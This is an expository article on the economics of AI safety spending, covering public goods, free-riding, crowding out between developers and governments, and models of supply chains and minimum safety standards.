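# Free-riding and strategic substitutes in private and public spending on AI safety

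## What safety spending is and who benefits from it

Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power that companies and governments use to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train advanced AI models and sell access to them) do much of the safety work themselves. Governments also pay for some of it, for example through the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading companies' models.

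The party that pays for safety rarely receives the whole benefit. A developer that prevents a large accident also protects its competitors, their customers and people who have never used an AI system, and none of them pay for the protection. Economic theory therefore predicts that developers left to themselves will spend too little. The usual remedies are public money and taxes, but new public money may lead developers to cut their own spending, and developers' profits limit how high a tax can go.

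### What the money buys

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main kinds of safety work. During training, engineers can remove hazardous material from the data and teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Before release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and look for ways around its safeguards by attacking it, which is known as red-teaming. After release, filters screen users' requests and the model's answers, staff watch for misuse, and incident reports record failures. Security measures protect the model from theft. Filters need extra computing power whenever the model is used, so part of the cost of safety grows with the number of customers.

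A developer earns some of this money back through its own sales. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. For each line of research, they asked whether it would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its product more useful. The largest group, 31 papers, dealt with human feedback. The best-known technique of this kind trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it for safety, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. Another 10 papers dealt with robustness, a model's ability to cope with unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks. Robustness is profitable because it lets companies sell AI for uses that require high reliability, such as surgical robots and driverless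 cars.

Other research offered the companies much less commercial return. Delaney and colleagues found one company paper on "model organisms", simple models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave so that they can test remedies, and none on the dangers that arise when several AI systems interact. They did not expect companies' incentives to work on either to grow much. Their count is two years old, leaves out unpublished research and measures papers rather than spending. Commercial return also does not fully explain what the companies publish. They published 19 papers on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model reaches its outputs from the numbers inside it, although its commercial benefit to them is indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may account for part of that.

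Even when safety spending makes a product more reliable, the developer does not receive the full value, because some of it goes to the many businesses that build their own services on the developer's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows that the developer may therefore spend too little on safety. Developers may also avoid research whose results could hurt sales, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out.

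Published research also helps competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likens safety research to basic science, which has early costs and gives much of its benefit to others. The same is true of testing. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, costs its maker money, while researchers, regulators and business customers can all use the results. A developer can keep its findings to itself. A method that makes a model safer sometimes makes it more capable too, and publishing it gives competitors both improvements. Attackers can also learn from a paper about defences.

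Security spending protects the developer's own valuable property, but a breach can also hurt outsiders. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a business that decides how widely to deploy AI when a breach is possible. The business weights its security losses by what it would lose itself. A planner acting for society multiplies that weight by 1 + *e*, where *e* reflects outsiders' losses, and never deploys AI more widely than the business would.

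Preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone, including people in countries with no AI industry. An AI developer's competitors also avoid the backlash that would follow one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, could devastate the entire sector.

### Public goods, externalities and free-riding

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. A lower chance that an AI system helps someone start a pandemic is an example. It protects people in Nairobi and San Francisco at once, whether or not they paid for it.

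An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), use the example of a self-driving car. The passengers are customers, and a manufacturer whose car injures them can expect lost sales, a worse reputation and lawsuits. A pedestrian hit by the car did not choose the manufacturer, so the manufacturer has less market incentive to take that harm into account.

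Someone free-rides when they contribute less than their own benefit would justify because other people's contributions also protect them. Suppose a testing programme costs $10 million and lowers each of three developers' expected accident losses by $6 million. Together they gain $18 million, so the programme is worth having, but no developer gains by paying for it alone, and each would like the other two to split the bill. The public also gains, but its benefit is not included in the $18 million or in any developer's accounts.

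Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, in which the cost of developing a product understates its cost to society. They give the example of sexual images made with AI without the consent of the person shown, where the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the developer does not. They write that companies have less incentive to spend on safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Courts could in principle make developers pay for the harm. It is uncertain whether existing liability law can do that for AI, because responsibility is spread across developers, application builders and users, and because it can be difficult to connect a harm to a particular design choice.

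This account rests mainly on theory. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), made a similar argument with comparisons to pollution and tobacco, and conceded that there was little empirical evidence on the question.

### Free-riding is different from racing

Competition may also lead developers to spend too little on safety. Safety work takes time, and when competitors are close behind, a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Bengio and colleagues class both this problem and harm to third parties as market failures, but discuss them separately. They extend the problem to countries, which may avoid safety measures that slow domestic AI development if they think other countries will not adopt them. Safety work also competes with development for computing power, since a chip running safety tests cannot train a stronger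 model at the same time.

Free-riding and racing can each occur without the other. Two developers that sell in separate markets have no race to win, but each still gains when the other helps prevent a shared catastrophe. Two direct competitors whose accidents hurt only themselves cannot free-ride on each other, but both may still skip tests to reach the market sooner. Writers on AI often treat the two problems as one. An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, blamed "privatized profits but socialized harms" for both developers' rush to be first and their low spending on safety. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) attributes free-riding partly to the costs falling on whoever slows down.

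If a government pays the whole cost of three extra months of testing, the developer no longer has a bill to leave to others, but it still loses three months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that choose how fast to develop, and it separates two reasons they hurry. Each company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, and each wants the commercial prize for arriving early. Gan holds safety effort fixed, so the model explains speed rather than safety budgets. Gan also notes that a rule designed to serve all the companies jointly would still leave out losses to everyone else. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how market structure affects the division of effort between speed and safety.

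The distinction goes back to at least 2016, when the research group AI Impacts applied the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods to AI. It compared the technical problem of building safe AI to asteroid defence, which one capable country can provide for all, and restraint among rival countries to the non-use of nuclear weapons, which requires every country to hold back. AI Impacts predicted that some government would make a serious attempt at the technical problem if there were no race, but it assumed that governments would lead AI development, which companies lead today.

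### How well the public-good idea fits

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the free-rider argument. A company cannot capture all the benefits of its safety work, while the costs directly reduce its profits, so companies, countries and research institutions may each wait for someone else to pay. The paper, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, then examines which parts of AI safety meet the definition of a public good.

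Knowledge is the part of AI safety that comes closest to being a public good. One developer's use of a testing protocol or an incident response plan does not limit another's, and research findings tend to spread even if patents or secrecy delay them. Computing power, research funding and specialist staff are not public goods. A specialist who works for one laboratory is unavailable to others, and a company can refuse to share its chips. Safety work can therefore produce a public good even though developers have to compete for the resources it requires.

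A harder difficulty is that some safety work also improves capability, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Better interpretability, for instance, can improve oversight of a model and also help engineers build a more powerful one. The paper lists some work that is fairly easy to separate from capability, such as monitoring tools, incident plans and shutdown mechanisms. Research on making systems follow human intentions and improvements in reliability are much harder to separate. This overlap gives a developer a private reason to pay for the work, which reduces the free-rider problem. But it also gives the developer, or its government, a reason to keep the results secret, which worsens the problem because other developers cannot use them.

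Blomquist and colleagues also worry that the label could make safety seem like everyone's responsibility, making it easier for the few companies and states that could do most about it to avoid blame. Companies may also invest less in safety research if they expect to bear the costs but have to share the results. The paper does not measure either effect, and it ends with a research agenda rather than policy proposals. Its sixteen authors come from universities and policy groups in several countries, including China, Britain and the United States, and did not all endorse every point.

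### How one party's spending changes another's

Separate efforts can combine in different ways. Blomquist and colleagues describe aggregate efforts, in which many contributions add up to a total, as when developers jointly write safety standards. In other cases protection depends on the weakest link, because unsafe development anywhere endangers everyone. In "best-shot" problems, a single breakthrough, such as a method for proving that a system will behave as intended, could serve all developers. These differences affect whether a party spends less when it sees others spend more.

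A party's best response is the amount of spending that serves it best, given what the others spend. A developer that funds research into detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models might do best to spend $50 million if nobody else funds such research, and $30 million if a government puts in $40 million. When more spending by one party lowers another's best response, the two parties' spending levels are strategic substitutes. Crowding out is the fall in one party's spending as a share of the rise in another's that caused it. Here the developer cuts its spending by $20 million in response to $40 million of new public money, so crowding out is 50 percent, and total spending rises from $50 million to $70 million instead of $90 million.

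Efforts are strategic complements when more effort by one party raises the amount that is best for another. Security against theft can work this way, because criminals who want a dangerous model will try to steal the least protected one. A developer that improves its security adds little to the world's safety while a competitor's similar model is still easy to steal. Once the competitor improves its security, the developer's own weaknesses matter more and further spending becomes worthwhile.

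An output levy is a charge on what a developer sells, either per unit or as a share of revenue. The unit could be the token, the short piece of text that language models process and developers often bill by. A levy of 1 percent on a developer with $20 billion in revenue would raise $200 million if sales stayed the same. Economists call a tax corrective, or Pigouvian, when its rate equals the harm the taxed activity does to others. If each million tokens added ten cents of expected accident losses for outsiders, the corrective rate would be ten cents per million tokens.

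Three questions follow. Do the safety efforts of developers and governments displace each other, and by how much? Can a levy on output help, either by charging developers for the risk they create or by raising money for safety, even though that money may lead developers to spend less on safety themselves? How high can the levy rate go before a developer expects to lose money and leaves the market?

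## The theory of shared contributions to safety

A small model can show when developers and governments displace each other's safety spending, and by how much. It leaves out profits, competition and taxes, so free-riding is the only reason anyone in the model spends too little.

### A model with two developers and a government

Several parties each choose an amount of safety effort. Party i's effort is sᵢ, and the efforts add up to total safety, S. At S = 0 there is no protection, and at S = 1 further effort would achieve nothing. Every party enjoys the whole of S, whoever supplied it, but some have more to lose from an accident than others. Party i's stake, vᵢ, measures how much it has to lose. Its benefit from safety is

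vᵢ(S − S²/2)

and its effort costs it

c·sᵢ²/2

where c sets how expensive safety work is.

The S²/2 term gives safety diminishing returns. When nobody has done anything, additional safety is worth vᵢ per unit to party i. At S = 0.5 it is worth half as much, because the cheapest and most obvious precautions are already in place. Doubling the effort quadruples the cost, as it might for a developer that has already hired the best safety researchers it can find.

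Each party does best to add effort until another unit costs as much as it is worth. Another unit is worth vᵢ(1 − S) and costs c·sᵢ, so

sᵢ = vᵢ(1 − S)/c.

Party i's own effort is on both sides of this formula, since S includes it. If R is the effort of everyone else, then S = R + sᵢ, and solving for sᵢ gives the best response:

sᵢ = vᵢ(1 − R)/(c + vᵢ).

Each extra unit of effort by the others changes party i's best response by −vᵢ/(c + vᵢ). This slope is always between −1 and 0, so efforts are strategic substitutes, but a party never cuts its effort by as much as the others raise theirs.

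Diminishing returns cause the substitution. If the benefit were linear, vᵢS, each party would choose vᵢ/c regardless of what the others did. Rising costs limit the substitution, because if every unit of effort cost the same, party i would have a fixed target for total safety and would cut its effort by a full unit for every unit that others supplied.

Suppose c = 4, two developers have a stake of 1 each, and a government has a stake of 4 because an accident would hurt many of its citizens. Adding up the parties' choices gives S = V/(c + V), where V is the sum of the stakes. Without the government, V is 2 and S is 0.33, and each developer supplies 0.17. When the government joins, V is 6 and S rises to 0.60. The government supplies 0.4 and each developer only 0.1. The developers have cut their combined effort by 0.13, a third of what the government supplies, so crowding out is 33 percent.

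Crowding out is smaller when measured in money than in effort. Because costs rise with the square of effort, the developers save 0.07 while the government spends 0.32, so crowding out is 22 percent. A study of budgets and a study of work done could therefore report different figures for the same event. Crowding out also depends on the number of developers. Ten developers with a stake of 1 each would together cut their effort by 71 percent of whatever the government supplied, though each would cut only a little.

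Even with the government's help, a total effort of 0.60 is too low. If each party counted the benefit to all three, it would add effort until V(1 − S) equalled c·sᵢ. Each would then supply 0.27, bringing S to 0.82. The government would do less than before and each developer would do nearly three times as much, because spreading the work evenly is cheaper when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

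The developers would not agree to this without compensation. The government's net gain, its benefit minus its costs, would rise from 1.36 to 1.79, but each developer's would fall from 0.40 to 0.33. One solution is for each party to pay a share of everyone's costs equal to its share of the total stake, which is a sixth for each developer and two thirds for the government. A developer that bears only a sixth of its own costs voluntarily chooses an effort of 0.27. Each developer's net gain is then 0.41 and the government's is 1.64, so all three are better off than when they act separately.

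Economists call such shares Lindahl prices. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian 1990) shows that two self-interested parties could arrive at them on their own. In the model, every unit of effort costs the same, and each party announces what fraction of the other's spending it will pay before either contributes. A party that offers a 10 percent subsidy pays ten cents for each dollar the other contributes, instead of the full dollar it would pay to contribute directly. Each party raises its offer until subsidising is no cheaper than contributing directly. Two identical parties end up paying half of each other's costs and provide the efficient amount. For AI, such a scheme would require someone to check what counts as safety spending, because a developer that pays only a sixth of its own bill has a strong incentive to relabel product work as safety.

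### Why it pays to commit early to spending little

The parties above choose their efforts at the same time. Suppose instead that the developers irrevocably fix their budgets first and the government then responds. The slope of the government's best response is −1/2, so it replaces half of any effort that a developer withholds. A developer that cuts its effort by 0.02 lowers total safety by only 0.01 and keeps the whole saving. Each developer therefore commits to an effort of 0.056 instead of 0.1. The government raises its effort from 0.40 to 0.44, but total safety S still falls from 0.60 to 0.56.

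Each developer does better by committing early, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both commit early than if neither does. If neither commits early, each has a net gain of 0.400. If only one does, its gain rises to 0.406 and the other's falls to 0.388. If both do, each gains 0.395.

The government can also gain by committing first. It then supplies 0.31 instead of 0.40, and the developers replace a third of the shortfall by raising their efforts from 0.10 to 0.12 each. Total safety falls further, to 0.54. The government's net gain rises from 1.36 to 1.38, while each developer's falls from 0.40 to 0.37. These results assume that the government cares only about its own stake. A government that also counted the developers' benefits and costs would commit to 0.42 and bring total safety to 0.61.

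The terms "strategic substitutes" and "strategic complements" come from *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985). In their theory, whether an aggressive move in one market helps a firm depends in part on whether it faces strategic substitutes or complements in another. A firm that commits to a larger output, for example, gains if its competitors respond by producing less, because their output lowers the price it can charge. The incentive is reversed for safety effort, because one party's effort helps the others. A party gains by committing to do little when efforts are substitutes, because the others then do more, and by committing to do a lot when they are complements.

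Varian proves a general version for two contributors. If being richer would lead each to spend more on both the public good and its other wants, their total contribution is never higher when one commits first than when they choose at the same time. In his simplest case, where every unit of effort costs the same, the first mover provides either all of the public good or none of it. In an example where the first mover values the good more than the second does, the first mover provides it only if the second values it less than about 37 percent as much. Otherwise, the second provides all of it.

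The order of moves therefore matters. If the party that values the good less goes first in that simple case, it contributes nothing, as it would have done anyway, so the total stays the same. Varian recommends this order to anyone who wants as much of the public good as possible. It is also better for the developers to go first in the example with two developers and a government, although total safety still falls. Varian also finds that the party that values the good less would pay more than the other to go first, because it can free-ride on a more generous partner.

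A first mover that does not know how much the second party values the good has another reason to hold back, because its contribution may only replace money that the second party would have spent anyway. A developer that is unsure whether its government is about to fund a large testing programme has the same reason to wait.

An early commitment works only if it is hard to undo. A developer that announces a small safety budget can still raise it if the government refuses to fill the gap, and the government knows this. Disbanding a safety team would therefore be more convincing than issuing a press release. People may also resent being exploited. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports that second movers in the laboratory sometimes punish a low first contribution by giving less than their own best response.

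### When moving money between contributors changes nothing

The parties in the example choose how much effort to make but have no budgets, so the model cannot be used to study what happens when a government moves money from one of them to another. Suppose instead that two developers each have $100 million to divide between safety and everything else. A dollar buys the same safety whoever spends it, and each developer would spend half its money on safety if the other spent nothing. When both contribute, each spends $33.3 million on safety and keeps $66.7 million for other uses, so their combined safety spending is $66.7 million.

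If a government then takes $20 million from the first developer and gives it to the second, the first has $80 million left and cuts its safety spending by the full $20 million, to $13.3 million. The second has $120 million and raises its safety spending by the same amount, to $53.3 million. Total safety spending is still $66.7 million, and each developer still keeps $66.7 million for other uses, although the second had 50% more money than the first after the transfer.

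Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, discovered this neutrality result. It holds even if the contributors have different preferences and would spend different shares of an extra dollar on the public good. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, generalised it and worked out when it no longer holds. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review the literature that followed and give a short proof.

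The proof treats each contributor as choosing the total amount of the public good rather than its own contribution. Its resources are its own money plus whatever the others contribute. Before the transfer, the first developer had $100 million of its own and $33.3 million of the other's safety spending. Afterwards it has $80 million and $53.3 million. Both pairs add up to $133.3 million, so it chooses the same total as before. The same is true of the second developer.

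Taxes can have the same effect. If the government takes $10 million from each developer and spends the $20 million on safety, each developer cuts its own contribution by $10 million, so the total stays at $66.7 million and crowding out is 100 percent. Crowding out was only a third in the earlier example because each party's costs rose with its own effort and the developers did not pay for the government's share.

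The result no longer holds when a transfer is large enough to make someone stop contributing. If the government moves $50 million from the first developer to the second, the first would have to cut its safety spending by more than the $33.3 million it was contributing, but it can only cut to zero. The second developer, now with $150 million, spends $75 million on safety, so total safety spending rises by $8.3 million.

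It also breaks down when the money comes from people who were not contributing. This exception is more important for AI, because most taxpayers pay nothing towards developers' safety work. If outside taxpayers provide the $20 million, the two developers still cut their own spending by a combined $13.3 million, so crowding out is 67 percent and the total rises to $73.3 million. Faias and colleagues describe how everyone can gain from such a transfer. Suppose two people who contribute nothing each give $1 to a third who does contribute. The third is $2 richer and spends more on the public good. If the extra spending is worth more than $1 to each of the other two, all three are better off.

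The effect of taxing a developer to pay for an outside agency's safety tests also depends on which of them can test the developer's model more cheaply. If the developer can, because its staff already know the system and have full access to it, the tax could lower total safety. If the agency can, perhaps because it can reuse the same tests on every company's models, the tax could raise total safety.

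A developer's private benefits from safety work reduce crowding out only if those benefits themselves have diminishing returns. If every unit of effort also earned a developer a fixed amount in extra sales, it would do more safety work, but the slope of its best response would stay the same. In the example with two developers and a government, crowding out would remain at a third. But a developer's first reliability test probably wins it more customers than its hundredth. Each further cut in testing therefore loses it more sales than the last, and public spending does not replace those sales.

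Other exceptions depend on how large contributors are and what they know. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality fails when contributors take account of their own effect on the prices of other goods. That could apply to AI developers, because a few of them buy a large share of the world's advanced chips. Barbieri and Malueg find that when contributors do not know each other's incomes, crowding out can be less than, equal to or greater than one-for-one. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, a laboratory test of Warr's theorem, found that redistribution left total contributions unchanged, although individuals adjusted their contributions by less than the theory predicts.

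Full crowding out is therefore a special case, and public spending on AI safety from general taxation does not meet its conditions. This alone rules out a crowding-out rate of 100 percent, but the theory does not give the actual rate.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

All of this assumes that efforts add up. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares that case with two others, building on a 1983 analysis by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Varian uses the example of a city defended by walls. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers will come over the lowest point, only the smallest effort counts (the weakest-link case). If there are several walls and only the highest one matters, only the largest effort counts (the best-shot case).

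The same stakes and costs as before, with c = 4, give very different levels of safety in the three cases.

| Total safety, S | Efforts add up | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers alone | 0.33 | up to 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Developers and government | 0.60 | up to 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Joint optimum for all three | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

In the weakest-link case, a developer gains nothing by doing more than the party that does least. It therefore matches the lowest effort among the others, up to 0.20, the most it would choose however much they did. Below that level, efforts are strategic complements, since the developer raises its own effort one-for-one with the lowest effort, and there is no crowding out. But any common level of effort from zero to 0.20 can persist, because no developer gains by raising its effort alone.

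A government willing to raise its effort to 0.50 cannot improve safety by doing so alone, because the developers remain the weakest links. It would have to pay for some of their security or require them to do more. If the two developers reach 0.20, that is also the best level for the two of them together, and Varian shows that this holds for any number of identical parties. The shortfall arises because the government has more at stake than the developers do.

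Best-shot safety, which depends only on the largest contribution, has the opposite problem. Without the government, one developer supplies 0.20 and the other nothing, and either could be the contributor in the model. Once the government supplies 0.50, neither developer has any reason to contribute. The laboratory results in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) match the theory, with the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

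The effect of adding parties also depends on how their efforts combine. Varian considers parties that value reliability equally but have different costs. When efforts add up, the party with the lowest cost sets the level of reliability, so a newcomer may raise it but cannot lower it. In the weakest-link case, the party with the highest cost sets the level, so each newcomer may lower it. If weakest-link risks dominate in AI, the arrival of more companies with dangerous models would reduce safety even if every existing developer kept its precautions.

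Moving first is harmless or helpful in the weakest-link case. The first party knows that the others will match it up to their limits, so it chooses the highest level they will all accept. A company that publishes strong security standards early could help its competitors in this way. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) studies another option, in which players commit in advance to rules for responding to each other. In weakest-link games, the most notable rule is to match the lowest investment. This rule lets a party promise a high level of effort without the risk of being the only one to make it.

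The legal remedy also depends on how efforts combine. When efforts add up, Varian finds that a court or regulator can reach the best outcome by making the party with the lowest cost of prevention pay a fine equal to the others' losses if an accident happens. In the weakest-link case, every party has to take care. Strict liability, which makes one party compensate the others for any accident, would fully insure the others and leave them no reason to protect themselves. A negligence rule avoids this by making a party pay only if it falls short of a set standard of care. A minimum security standard for developers could serve a similar purpose. In the example, the right standard would be 0.33, which is more than the developers would choose without the threat of liability.

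### Which AI risks fit which case

Some safety work does add up across contributors, such as testing the same models for dangerous abilities or collecting incident reports. If a public institute has already tested a model for biological weapons risks, the developer learns less by running similar tests. The contributors do not have to be competitors. Tsoy, for instance, models safety investment by both a model provider and the businesses that use its model. But one contributor's work displaces another's only to the extent that the two overlap, so an institute that tests for biological risks does little to reduce the value of a developer's work on cyberattacks.

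Theft of a dangerous model and misuse by criminals who can choose which company's model to use are closer to weakest-link problems. The fit is imperfect because attackers do not always know which company is easiest to rob, and a less capable model may be useless to them. Where the fit is good, one reluctant company can undo the work of all the others. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* predicts such holdouts and argues that companies will resist costly measures unless the rules apply consistently to competitors.

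When any developer could cause a disaster on its own, safety efforts are complements, because one developer's precautions add more to everyone's safety when its competitors are careful. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an essay in an online series on modelling AI governance, describes developers that each have an independent chance of causing a disaster for everyone, so the world is safe only if all of them avoid one. Suppose a developer can remove a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster itself. If its competitor has a 50 percent chance of causing one, the precaution raises everyone's chance of safety from 45 to 50 percent. If the competitor's risk is only 10 percent, the same precaution raises it from 81 to 90 percent.

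That effect is weak when the risks are small. If the competitor's chance of causing a disaster falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, the value of the developer's own precautions rises by only about 1 percent. Each developer's best response then hardly depends on what the others do, so there is little crowding out. A government that makes one company's models safer does not make another company's models less likely to fail.

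Free-riding in the broad sense can persist even without crowding out. In the essay's example, a risky action triples a developer's payoff but carries a 50 percent chance of leaving everyone with nothing. Each developer gets 1 if both play safe and 0.75 on average if both take the risk. But taking the risk raises a developer's expected payoff by half whether the other plays safe (from 1 to 1.5) or takes the risk (from 0.5 to 0.75), so each takes it regardless of what the other does. Evidence that public spending does not displace private spending would therefore not show that private spending was high enough.

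Research breakthroughs come closest to the best-shot case, and a single government with enough at stake might pay for such research alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that some states may be what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", meaning parties that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. They also warn that powerful states acting alone could intensify the race between them. Developers could also share the cost of research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that if the law made them insure through a mutual company, which they would own together, they would in effect be paying for a joint venture in safety research.

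A breakthrough also has to reach the models that people use. If one laboratory discovered a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems, every developer with a dangerous model would still have to apply it at its own expense. Public funding for the discovery might displace private research, but paying the developers that lag behind to adopt it could lead the others to do more.

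## Theoretical models of safety spending in AI markets and races

Four other models include customers, prices and competitors. Two describe a supply chain in which one company trains a general-purpose AI model and other businesses adapt it for their customers. The other two describe developers racing to build more powerful AI. The four models differ on whether one party's safety effort replaces another's or encourages it.

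### A model provider and its business customers

Tsoy models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty. More safety training makes these accidents rarer. The provider first decides how much safety data to collect, then bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model. The agencies then decide how much safety data of their own to add, and finally compete for customers.

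The provider's data protects every agency, while an agency's data protects only itself. But the provider's data fits each agency's needs less well, so *n* data points from the provider do only as much good as *n*^ρ points from the agency, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If an agency adds *k* points, its total safety is *k* + *n*^ρ, and accidents add this much to the cost of each sale:

b/(k + n^ρ)^β

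Here b sets how expensive accidents are and β sets how quickly extra data reduces them.

Each data point costs the agency the same amount, λ, but saves it less than the previous one did. The agency therefore has a fixed target for total safety, at which one more point saves exactly what it costs:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The letter A stands for how much the agency's profit falls when its costs rise. The agency adds whatever the provider has left undone, so its own investment is

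k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

Suppose k_m is 10 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider invests 25, its data is worth 5 to each agency, and each agency adds another 5. If the provider invests 100, its data is worth 10 and the agencies add nothing. Total safety is 10 in both cases, so crowding out is complete as long as the agencies are still investing. The provider raises total safety only by investing more than 100. Investing 144, for example, raises it to 12.

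Complete crowding out is not necessarily bad here. If the provider raises its investment from 25 to 100 data points, it pays for 75 more and each agency pays for 5 fewer. With 20 agencies, that saves 100 data points. If a data point costs everyone the same, the industry gets the same safety for less money. Crowding out would be 133 percent when measured in money, even though no customer would be less safe.

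The provider may still decline to make that investment. Suppose it charges a subscription and has half the bargaining power, so it collects half of what its data saves the agencies. Going from 25 to 100 would earn it 50 and cost it 75, so it stays at 25. Everyone could gain if the agencies paid part of the cost, but each agency bargains separately, and only after the provider has invested. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem. It is a form of free-riding, although here it raises the industry's costs and leaves safety unchanged.

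Charging by the token weakens the provider's incentive to invest. A token fee adds to the cost of every sale, so an agency that pays it also loses business to competitors and is willing to pay less for a safer model. If the 20 agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the provider's investment falls from 25 to about 15. The agencies again make up the difference.

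Total safety also rises or stays the same when accidents cost the agencies more, the market is larger or the provider has more bargaining power. It falls or stays the same when prices for data or the agencies' other inputs are higher. When there are more agencies, each earns less profit, which lowers their target k_m. But the provider also has more customers paying for its data, and if there are enough of them, it invests so much that the agencies stop investing.

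Competition among the agencies encourages safety in this model. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from the others. It ignores their losses, so the agencies together invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. They may even invest more than is best for companies and consumers combined. With three agencies this happens if their services score above 0.78 for similarity, and with two it never happens. That calculation leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. Including it usually makes more safety investment desirable. However, a safer model is cheaper to use, so businesses use it more and have more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

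A minimum safety standard for the agencies has no effect if it is at or below the 10 they would reach anyway. A standard of 12 makes each agency add 7 instead of 5, while the provider still invests 25. If the regulator instead requires the provider to invest 64, the agencies cut their own investment to 2 and total safety stays at 10. Very strict standards could lead the agencies to give up the model or the provider to leave the market.

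The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. If β is 1 and the government pays half of the agencies' data costs, their target rises from 10 to about 14. The provider cuts its investment from 25 to about 6, because its data now saves the agencies less money, but the agencies more than make up for the cut. If the government pays half of the provider's costs instead, the provider invests 100 and total safety stays at 10. A subsidy to the provider raises safety only when the agencies have stopped investing. Tsoy points out that it could still help with the collective-action problem, and that a tax on the companies could pay for part of it.

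Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider doesn't affect safety either, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. New liability can raise safety investment, but it also makes the business less profitable, which weakens the incentive to invest.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. Agencies have a safety target because they bear the losses from these errors themselves, so an accident that hurt only outsiders would not enter the formula for k_m. The crowding out occurs between a supplier and its customers. An agency does not respond to other agencies' safety investments, and adding more providers changes their fees but not how much anyone invests. The result therefore gives no reason to expect OpenAI to spend less on safety when Google DeepMind spends more.

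### When a weak standard lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard for businesses that use an AI model can reduce safety. In Tsoy's model, such a standard may be useless but never reduces safety. The paper considers a supply chain with one general-purpose developer and a specialist business that adapts the developer's AI model. The regulator first announces any safety standards, and the two companies agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then builds the AI model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

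Suppose a developer and a specialist split revenue equally, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost equals the square of its own contribution. A company that adds *x* gains 0.5*x* in revenue and pays *x*², so it maximizes its profit by adding 0.25. The final product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875. Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 regardless of how much the developer has added, because each unit of safety brings in the same revenue and the specialist pays only for its own contribution.

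Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product would have reached 0.50 without the rule, but the rule allows the developer to do nothing and leave the specialist to meet the standard alone. The specialist complies because it still makes a profit of 0.005 and would earn nothing by withdrawing. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

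The fall can be much larger. When the companies split revenue equally, every standard between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and a standard just above 0.375 reduces it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue, some standard reduces safety. The range of such standards is wider when the developer receives more of the revenue. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and again found that standards just below the unregulated level could reduce safety when regulators imposed them mainly on the specialist.

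Tsoy attributes the different results to the quadratic costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining in Laufer and colleagues' model. In the formulas, Tsoy's agencies already make up for any shortfall by the provider, so a standard below their own target gives the provider nothing new to exploit. Laufer and colleagues' specialist would not make up for a shortfall voluntarily, but the standard forces it to, which can turn independent efforts into strategic substitutes.

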